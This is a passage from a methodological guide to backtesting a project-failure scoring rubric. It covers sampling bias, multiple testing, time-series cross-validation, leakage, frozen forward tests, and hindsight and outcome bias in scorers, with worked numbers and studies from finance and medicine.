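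| Score | Failed | Survived, in sample | Failure rate in sample | Survived, in register | Failure rate in register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 12 | 14% | 108 | 2% |
| 4–6 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 54 | 10% |
| 7–10 | 12 | 2 | 86% | 18 | 40% |

If scores in the same row count as ties, the failed project wins 330 of the 400 pairs in the sample and 2,970 of the 3,600 pairs in the register. The AUC is 0.825 in both, though a real sample of 20 survivors would differ somewhat by chance. But anyone using the sample would tell the board that a project scoring 8 has an 86% chance of failing, when the rate in the register is 40%.

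Across the whole register, forecasts based on the sample's failure rates have a Brier score of 0.161. Forecasting the overall failure rate of 10% for every project gives a score of 0.090. So even though the rubric ranks projects well, these forecasts are less accurate than ones that ignore it.

The analysts can correct this because they know they sampled one survivor in nine. They convert each probability to odds and divide the odds by nine. For scores of 7–10, odds of 12 to 2 become 12 to 18, which is a probability of 40%. The corrected forecasts have a Brier score of 0.073. Without a sampling frame, the analysts would not know what to divide by. Similarly, *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that in studies of medical tests, researchers cannot work out the absolute probability of disease if they take patients and healthy controls from a population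 of unknown size.

Rebalancing data when building a model has a similar effect. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, rebalancing did not improve the AUC but made models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer.

The AUC remains valid only if the analysts choose cases within each group without regard to the score or anything related to it. Suppose they take 15 notorious failures, 12 scoring 7–10 and three scoring 4–6, and 20 celebrated successes, 18 scoring 0–3 and two scoring 4–6. The AUC is now 0.99, although the rubric and the register haven't changed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this problem in medicine, where researchers often compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls. It cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited patients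 and controls separately tended to overstate a test's performance about threefold.

### Recording what was left out

The analysts should record how many cases they removed at each step and why. Chandak and colleagues report these counts for their training questions: they started with 744,963, had 295,274 left after checking validity, and kept 52,183 at the end. Such totals show where most of the cases were lost, but for a backtest the analysts also need to look up the outcomes of the excluded cases after scoring.

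When data has a known gap, it helps to state which way the gap pushes the result. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a test of trading strategies on a current list of shares, which left out most delisted companies. Their omission makes active trading look better than it was. The test still found no advantage for active trading, so the gap does not undermine its conclusion.

The agency's analysts can also test how much their exclusions could affect the AUC. Suppose the register had listed six more failed projects, and the analysts dropped them because no documents survived. If all six would have scored 0–3, the AUC for the full register would be 0.70, not 0.825.

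## Rubrics built after the history was known

The agency's analysts wrote their five-item rubric in 2026, when they already knew how the projects had ended. That knowledge could have influenced their choice of items, weights and thresholds, so the test can still be unfair even if the packets hold only documents from 2018 or earlier, the projects come from the old register, and the scorers have never heard of them.

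The analysts included the item on suppliers because they remembered a supplier's 2021 bankruptcy. Suppose 12 of the 20 failed projects and 6 of the 20 survivors depended heavily on one supplier. For six of the failed projects, that supplier was the company that went bankrupt. For a yes-or-no item, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, here 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.30)/2 = 0.65. Without the six projects that the bankruptcy ruined, it is 0.56. Blind scorers working from 2018 documents could mark this item correctly for every project, and the AUC would still be 0.65. But in 2018 the analysts would have had no particular reason to choose this item over one on dependence on a single minister or data centre.

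Knowledge of the history can also shape weights and thresholds. An analyst who has noticed several failures between 18% and 20% over budget may give 2 points for any overrun above 18%, whereas someone in 2018 would probably have picked a round number. The Economist (2015) notes that people designing a trading strategy today know to avoid bank shares in 2007 and 2008. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected something similar about the components of the leading index.

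A partial guard is to use a checklist published before the as-of date as the whole rubric, without changing it. The analysts would have to choose the checklist before seeing how well any of the candidate checklists ranks the 40 projects.

### The best of many worthless rubrics

Analysts who remember nothing about the projects can still fit a rubric to them by trying several versions and keeping the one that does best. If each of the five items can be left out, used with strict thresholds or used with lenient ones, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible rubrics.

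A worthless rubric, whose scores have nothing to do with failure, has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but luck moves it up or down in any one test. With m failures, n survivors and no tied scores, the standard deviation is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 20 failures and 20 survivors, the standard deviation of a worthless rubric's AUC is √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. (Ties make it slightly smaller.) The best of N independent worthless rubrics then has an average AUC of about 0.5 + 0.092 × M, where M is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 rubrics, M is 1.87, which gives an average AUC of about 0.67.

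| Worthless rubrics tried | Average AUC of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 |

A worthless rubric reaches an AUC of 0.70 in only about 1.5% of tests, so an analyst who tried just one rubric and got 0.70 would have reason to be impressed. The best of 20 independent worthless rubrics reaches 0.70 about 26% of the time. The 242 rubrics share items, so they amount to far fewer independent tries, but probably still enough to make a high AUC easy to find.

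More cases reduce the problem. With 59 failures and 59 survivors, the best of 20 worthless rubrics averages only 0.60.

### Correcting for the number of tries

Most of the work on this problem comes from finance, where a computer can test thousands of trading strategies in an afternoon. Researchers there usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for M:

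M ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve. For ten tries the formula gives 1.57. With one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of ten worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.57, which many investors would consider very good.

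The expected maximum Sharpe ratio shrinks by a factor of √y with y years of data. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length. A researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, even if none of them has any value.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, applies the same idea to one reported result. It is calculated as

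Φ((SR − SR₀) / s)

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of all the strategies tried if every one is worthless, and s is the standard error of SR, adjusted for lopsided returns and extreme gains or losses. Suppose the best of 45 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. SR₀ is 1 and s is about 0.45, so the result is Φ(1.12), or 87%, which is below the usual 95% threshold. If the researcher hid the other 44 strategies, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be above 99.9%.

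The correction therefore depends on an accurate count of the rubrics tried, so the agency's analysts should log every rubric they test on the 40 projects, including ones they drop after a glance at the results. The count is still usually too low, because analysts also reject versions in their heads based on what they remember from the news, and a log can't capture those.

Keeping some cases back for a final test (a hold-out) helps only if the analysts use them once. If they try 20 rubrics on the held-back cases and report the best, they have the same problem the table above shows. Bailey and colleagues also mention a common complaint that a hold-out is hard to trust when the researcher had access to the full data all along.

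*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a model's apparent skill can disappear even when researchers are careful. The team trained a language model to forecast moves in large American shares from company news, and measured it by the information coefficient, the correlation between its forecasts and the moves that followed. They chose the settings on two quarters of 2025, logged every variant, froze the plan, and put the prices for January to July 2026 behind a software lock that they opened once.

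The model's result appeared to replicate, with an information coefficient of 0.055 in the first of the two quarters and 0.065 in the second, but on the locked data the coefficient was 0.020, not clearly different from zero. Every other model with a clearly positive result in 2025 also did worse on the locked data. Some trading conditions that the team had picked using both quarters also failed, despite earlier Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8. The market may have changed between 2025 and 2026, but choosing the best 2025 results would produce the same pattern.

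### Walk-forward testing and purged cross-validation

If a computer chooses the weights, the testers can control which cases it uses. Walk-forward testing repeats, year by year, what an analyst would have done. Suppose the agency has project scores from the end of each year from 2009 to 2018, and an outcome counts if it occurs within two years.

1. The computer fits the weights to cases whose two years were over by the first test date. To score projects at the end of 2014, it may use those scored at the end of 2012 or earlier.
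2. It scores the 2014 projects with those weights.
3. It moves forward a year, adds the 2013 projects, refits the weights and scores the 2015 projects.
4. When it reaches the last year, the testers compare all the test scores with the outcomes.

The two-year gap in the first step is easy to forget, but without it the training data would include projects that were still running on the simulated scoring date.

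Walk-forward testing wastes data because it never tests on the early years. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable. If no model trains on the future, the share of the data in the smallest training set and the share used for testing can't add up to more than 100%. For example, testing on the last 70% of the data means fitting the first model on 30% or less.

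Ordinary cross-validation gets around this limit by training on future data. It divides the cases into, say, five groups, fits the weights on four and tests them on the fifth, repeating this until every group has been the test group. Li tried it on pure noise, where the correct information coefficient is zero. The coefficient was 0.32 when the cases were shuffled into groups, and 0.004 when each group was a continuous stretch of time. Both versions trained on the same amount of future data, so the inflated result came from training cases that were right next to the test cases in time.

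Purged cross-validation removes those neighbours. For the agency's ten years of projects it would work like this:

1. The testers sort the cases by date and divide them into five blocks of two years.
2. They set one block aside as the test, for example 2013 and 2014. The outcomes of these projects arrive between the end of 2013 and the end of 2016.
3. They remove ("purge") every training case whose two-year outcome period overlaps with that of a test case. This removes 2012 and 2015.
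4. They also leave out a further stretch after the test block, called an embargo, because later packets may describe the aftermath of events in the test period. An embargo of one year removes 2016.
5. The computer fits the weights to the remaining years (2009 to 2011, 2017 and 2018) and scores the test block.
6. They repeat this for each of the other blocks.

A long project can appear in several years, so the testers should also remove any project in the test block from the training years. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), which studied effects that last only days, purged five days on each side of the test block.

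Practitioners disagree about which method is better. One version of purged cross-validation holds out several blocks at a time, in every possible combination. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a 2024 comparison found that this version limits overfitting better, but walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. Li's results give a reason to prefer walk-forward testing. Purging works when the effects of past events fade quickly, but it can't correct for conditions that change over time, because the model has still been trained on outcomes from later years.

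Neither method would correct the agency's supplier item, because both restrict what the computer learns, and the analysts who wrote the item in 2026 had already seen all ten years.

### Leakage across the sciences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have collected reviews that found leakage in studies using machine learning. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reports 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

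The list includes only reviews that found errors, so these figures do not give the share of all research that is affected. The share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Much of this leakage is unrelated to dates. Only four of the 41 reviews list training on data from after the test period. At least eight list choosing a model's inputs by looking at the test cases as well as the training cases, which is closer to the agency's mistake. The agency added the supplier item to its rubric in this way, except that it relied on its memory of the cases.

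Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests were far more accurate than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found 12 papers that shared complete code and data, and reran the analyses. Four had leakage, the same four that claimed the complex models were better.

In one of the four, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so each set influenced the other. Two more wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Nobody could have found these errors from the papers alone, so an outsider checking a backtest needs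 the code and the data.

### How backtested scores did afterwards

Once a score has been in use for a few years, later results show how much of its backtested performance was real. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 company characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict share returns. For each, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month over the years the original studies covered.

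The return was 26% lower between the end of the original data and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication. If the predictors had reflected only luck, the return would have dropped to about zero as soon as the original data ended. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, since some traders probably learned of the findings before publication and reduced the profit by trading on them. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to traders who read the published research.

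Newer predictors have held up less well. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that the drop in the Sharpe ratio grew by about five percentage points with each later year of publication. Researchers may now try more variants, or traders may react faster, but the year of publication can't distinguish between these explanations.

A paper that Alpha Architect (2018) summarises found a larger drop for commercial strategies. Across 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted, the median deterioration between the backtest and live use was 73%. This isn't directly comparable with the 26%, as the strategies and measures differ. But banks have an incentive to promote the strategies with the best backtests, which are also the most likely to have been lucky.

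The most direct evidence linking the decline to repeated tries comes from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later results. Luck over a period as short as six months would weaken the link even for a good algorithm, but it would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the number of backtests.

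Medical scores have lost much less. Reviewers of cardiovascular risk models compared the AUC in each outside test with the AUC the developers had reported, and clinicians judged how closely the new patients resembled the original ones. The reviewers measured the percentage change in the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.77 to 0.74 counts as an 11% drop.

| New patients compared with the original ones | Outside tests | Median change | Effect on an AUC of 0.77 |
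|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | 0.76 |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | 0.75 |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | 0.72 |

Overfitting lowers accuracy even when the new patients are just like the old ones, so the first row is the best guide to its size. Much of the further decline in the other rows probably comes from differences between the patients. The first row may slightly understate the loss, because it includes tests on data that the developers had split off from their own, and developers tend to report better results than outsiders do. Still, a typical loss of 0.01 in AUC is small, and the agency should expect to lose more because it has only 40 projects and its rubric was written from memory.

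### Freezing the rubric and waiting

The strongest guard is to freeze the rubric, score cases that are still undecided, and wait for the outcomes. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher quoted by The Economist, considers this the only true test on new data, though few investors have the patience for it. Bailey and colleagues describe an early example, in which David Leinweber and a co-author presented a trading strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

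In 2026 the agency could do the same with the projects now under way. The analysts would first write a plan that lists the projects and sets out the items, scales, weights and thresholds, how to treat missing documents, what counts as failure and by what deadline, and what AUC would count as success. If a language model does the scoring, the plan would also include its exact version and instructions. Every project would then be scored, and the analysts would lock the scores away with the plan.

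Somebody outside the team has to be able to confirm the date of the plan. Researchers often publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. But a team could write its plan today, hash it and claim that it dates from last year. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) acknowledges that its hashes show the files are unchanged but not when they were frozen. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) calls a plan like this "prespecified" and reserves "preregistered" for one with a trustworthy date. Depositing the plan in a public registry, or sending its hash to an auditor on the day it is frozen, would let outsiders confirm the date.

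The electricity researchers had also planned to test on future data, but to meet a deadline they used the latest period that the first author had not worked with. Such a period is a useful hold-out, but it offers less protection than a forward test because its outcomes already exist.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a larger forward test, in which the organisers asked teams to use data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths from armed conflict in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June and the organisers stored them until the outcomes were known. Because a single year provides little data, the organisers also asked for backtests covering 2018 to 2023. This is a sensible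 compromise if they report the forward-test and backtest results separately.

In a forward test, unlike a backtest, the scores can change the outcomes. If the agency's board cancels a project because it scored 9, the score has caused the failure it predicted. If the board sends in its best managers and they rescue the project, a good warning counts as a false alarm. The board should therefore not see the scores until the test is over. If withholding them would be irresponsible, the analysts should record every decision that the scores influenced.

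### How many cases a forward test needs

A standard approximation gives the variance of an AUC whose true value is A, with m failures and n survivors:

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If A is 0.5, this reduces to the earlier formula for a worthless rubric.

Suppose the rubric's true AUC is 0.70 and one project in ten fails. The agency wants an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the AUC is above some benchmark B. It needs enough projects that

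0.70 − B ≥ 1.96s₀ + 0.84s₁

where s₀ is the standard deviation if the true AUC is B and s₁ is the standard deviation if it is 0.70. For B = 0.5, the left side is 0.20. With 18 failures and 162 survivors the right side is 0.201, which is just too large, and with 19 and 171 it is 0.196. The agency therefore needs 190 projects.

| Aim | Failures | Survivors | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the AUC is above 0.5 | 19 | 171 | 190 |
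| Show that the AUC is above 0.6 | 76 | 684 | 760 |
| Estimate the AUC to within 0.05 either way | 142 | 1,278 | 1,420 |

Beating 0.5 is a low standard, since the board could probably do it by looking only at budget overruns. If that simple rule has an AUC of 0.6, the second row is the more useful target. The number of failures matters most because failures are the scarce cases. In a civil-war study described by Kapoor and Narayanan, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks, and the model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

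If the agency has 200 projects running and counts failures within three years, it can reach the first target in that time, provided that at least 19 projects fail. The second target would take about four times as many projects, so the agency would have to pool its cases with other agencies or keep adding new ones for years. The wait can be much longer in finance. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before anyone can be 99.9% confident that it is better than noise.

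For an earlier indication, the analysts can also test whether the score predicts an outcome that can be observed sooner, such as missing the next major milestone within six months. They should name that outcome in the frozen plan, because choosing it later from several candidates would give them more chances to find a good result by luck.

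## How knowing the outcome changes a scorer's judgement

Freezing a rubric fixes its items and weights, but a scorer still has to read each packet and assign the points, and may assign them differently if they know which projects failed. Experiments in psychology and medicine suggest how large the difference can be.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias has three parts, which can occur separately or together, according to Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*:

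- Memory: people who made a forecast remember it as closer to the actual outcome than it was.
- Foreseeability: people believe that they saw the outcome coming.
- Inevitability: people think the outcome was bound to happen, or give it a higher probability than people who don't know about it.

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Suppose a project manager hired a supplier with a 5% chance of going bankrupt, which then went bankrupt. A reviewer shows hindsight bias if they now think the risk had been 30%, and outcome bias if they accept the 5% but call the choice careless because of the bankruptcy.

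In a rubric, the sense that the outcome was inevitable matters most for items about how serious a risk was, and outcome bias matters most for items about how well managers ran the project.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave Israeli students four possible outcomes and a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence stating the outcome. Each of these four groups read a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

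Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from students who did not know the outcome and 38% from those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, across four events, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened. The probability rose by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled.

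The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Its average rating was 5.78 among students who had read that the British won, 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 among those given no outcome. A scorer makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a memo is serious enough for 2 points.

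*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports on focus groups in which doctors discussed a patient's case and learned halfway through how it ended. After hearing that it had ended in a homicide, doctors tended to point out passages about risk to others that they had previously given less attention. This is weak evidence, since the results are preliminary and cover a sample of only ten, but it shows how the same documents can lead to a different score once the scorer knows the outcome.

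Raising a probability after learning the outcome can be rational. In Fischhoff's example, somebody has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas then win another, that person has good reason to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in such wars. In a backtest, though, even a sensible update is look-ahead bias, because nobody could have made it on the as-of date.

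People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. If the agency's analysts ask a former manager in 2026 what she expected of a project in 2018, her answer may have shifted in the same way.

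### How large and how consistent the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. With two groups of equal size, that correlation equals about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. The 2004 review found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so 0.39 may be a little high for somebody scoring project files.

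Results from single experiments vary more. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

Groß and Bayen found the reverse for two of the three parts of hindsight bias. They had 91 adults listen to 16 everyday stories, first without the endings and then with them. After hearing the endings, people rated the outcomes 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable on scales from 0 to 100. But their memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards what happened.

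Both ratings fell further after bad endings. The stories did not explain their endings, and most people had expected things to go well, which may be why they found the bad endings hard to make sense of. A project file usually contains plenty that could explain a failure, so ordinary hindsight bias seems more likely there. But a scorer who finds a failure baffling might give it too few points, which would lower the measured AUC.

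### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated this decision and others like it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

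Readers of a medical case might take a bad outcome as evidence that the physician missed something and so made a bad decision. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one gamble, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although he could not have known where the wheel would stop.

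Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings for success and failure differed by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and by 0.77 when the patient did. Most participants thought outcomes should count, whereas scorers using a rubric are meant to ignore them. The 44 who thought outcomes should not count are a better comparison, and among them the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations. That estimate is rough because the group was so small (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

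### When doctors score the same case with different endings

Experiments in which professionals grade case files come closest to rubric scoring. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the anaesthetists called the care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent.

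Van Sassen and colleagues ran a similar test with 62 doctors who supervise trainees, mostly in general practice. Each supervisor scored six invented cases on a scale of 1 to 10, three with a good ending and three with a bad one. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lungs. The antibiotics work in the good version, while in the bad version the patient has a clot and gets worse. The trainee's reasoning is the same in both. Across the six cases, scores averaged 6.26 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the ending could decide whether a trainee passed.

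The supervisors also wrote harsher comments after a bad ending, making an average of 2.35 negative points per case, compared with 1.80 after a good one. But about 97% of all their points concerned the trainee's reasoning, not the result, so someone reading the comments on a single case could easily have thought they judged the reasoning alone. The same could happen with a scorer's notes on a project.

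In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned case endings to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. One version had no ending, which shows how doctors judge a case when they don't know the outcome. The doctors said whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been.

| Case | Ending | Doctors who rated the care adequate | Estimated chance of a bad outcome |
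|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Good | 88% | 20% |
| Trauma | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Good | 43% | 32% |
| Chest pain | Bad | 5% | 62% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Good | 24% | 38% |

Telling doctors that a case ended badly, rather than withholding the ending, multiplied their estimated odds of a bad outcome by 2.7, 1.6 and 1.7 in the three cases. These increases are close to the doubling that Fischhoff found among students, and the doctors' years of experience made no difference. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, telling doctors that it ended well tripled the share who called the care adequate.

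A fourth case, about a headache, showed no effect. The care was excellent and the bad outcome was rare, so there may have been little room for disagreement. If the same applies to projects, knowing the outcome should change scores less for items such as budget overrun, which a scorer can calculate from two figures, than for items such as how untried the technology is.

### How much this raises the AUC

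Suppose the scores of failed and surviving projects each follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If we pick one failed project and one survivor at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the failed project scores higher is therefore

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. A rubric that separates the groups by 0.5 standard deviations has an AUC of Φ(0.354), or 0.64. If knowing the outcomes leads scorers to widen the gap by another 0.5, the AUC rises to Φ(0.707), or 0.76. A worthless rubric, with no real separation, rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

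| Real separation | AUC without outcome knowledge | Knowledge adds 0.25 | Knowledge adds 0.5 | Knowledge adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Small changes in scoring are enough to widen the gap by 0.5 standard deviations. If the agency's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 1 point out of 10. Scorers would add that much by giving half the failed projects one extra point on a single item and half the survivors one point less.

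The experiments suggest that 0.5 is a plausible size, but they don't establish it for project files. Their standard deviations mostly reflect disagreement between people judging the same case. Scores for real projects also vary because the projects differ, so a one-point shift would amount to fewer standard deviations.

Testing more projects doesn't reduce this error, and can make it more convincing. With 20 failures and 20 survivors, a worthless rubric reaches 0.64 by luck about 7% of the time, so a careful analyst would give that result little weight. With 200 of each, the standard deviation due to luck is only 0.029, and 0.64 is almost five standard deviations above guessing. The analysts would then have a highly significant result that came entirely from the scorers' knowledge of the outcomes.

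Probability forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every project a 0.5 chance of failure has a Brier score of 0.25. If learning the outcomes doubles the odds the forecaster gives to whatever happened, the probability of failure becomes 0.67 for projects that failed and 0.33 for those that survived. The Brier score improves to 0.11 without any forecasting skill.

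### Whether instructions help

Telling scorers to ignore the outcome is the simplest guard, but it may do little. Fischhoff asked 80 students to read the passages with an outcome attached and answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the stated outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it. Without the instruction, the gap was 10.8 points, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

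Later findings are mostly similar. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. Reflection didn't help either. When the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study scored each trainee again after writing their comments, the gap between scores for good and bad endings stayed the same.

In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who knew an outcome first estimated its probability with hindsight, giving 58.9% on average. When they then had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight effect. Part of the bias may come from how people understand the question, since people asked how likely an event was may assume they should use everything they know.

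Unlike Fischhoff's students, these people had just given an estimate with hindsight, which may have made it easier to see what they had to correct. The average can also be correct while individual estimates are wrong. If a scorer compensates by taking a point off the score of every failed project, scores that hindsight had not affected will end up too low, and those it had strongly affected will still be too high.

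Another suggestion is to have scorers consider how the case could have ended differently. This is reasonable if, as Fischhoff suggests, people who know an outcome struggle to imagine any other. But seeing the alternatives is not enough, because Fischhoff's students saw all four outcomes and had to give each one a probability, and knowing the outcome still affected their judgement. Scorers would probably need to write down reasons to expect the other ending, and even then the pooled results give little reason to think it would work.

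A more specific prompt may work better for outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which the bias shrank when people focused on the decision makers' intentions before rating the decisions. The agency could ask scorers to write down what a project's managers knew and were trying to achieve before scoring any item about management.

The rubric should tell scorers to use only what the packet supports, since some may otherwise think they can use what they remember. But the analysts can't assume the instruction worked, so they also need scores from people who don't know how the projects ended.

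## Hiding the outcome and scoring again

Telling scorers to ignore an outcome seems to do little, so it is better to hide it from them. For its 40 projects, the agency needs new scorers who don't know which projects failed, and packets that don't reveal it. The agency can then compare the new scores with those its analysts gave when they knew the outcomes, and estimate how much that knowledge changed the result.

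Researchers already hide results this way when they score documents. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, had to rate published medical trials on scales from 1 to 5, for example on how far an outcome depended on personal judgement. To keep the trials' findings from influencing the ratings, they blanked out every table, graph and passage in the PDFs that described the comparison they were studying. Two investigators then rated the edited reports separately, and neither accidentally saw a hidden result.

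### A blinded scoring run

The agency needs an editor to prepare the packets, an outcome holder to keep the list of failures, and at least two scorers. The person who gathered the documents may know some of the outcomes, so that person takes no further part.

1. The outcome holder records which projects failed, using a definition fixed in advance, and stores the list where nobody else can open it. They also give each project a random code, such as P17.
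2. The editor replaces the names of projects, people, suppliers and places with consistent labels. If "Supplier A" appears in three contracts, a scorer can still see that the project depends on it.
3. The editor removes traces of later events. Every document dates from 2018 or earlier, but the copy may have an inquiry's exhibit number, a later handwritten note or a revealing file name.
4. The editor replaces figures that could identify a project with ones that work equally well for the rubric. A budget that has grown from 412 million to 515 million becomes "25% over budget".
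5. Somebody outside the team takes a sample of the packets and tries to identify the projects with a search engine. If they succeed, the editor changes the editing rules and applies them to all 40 packets.
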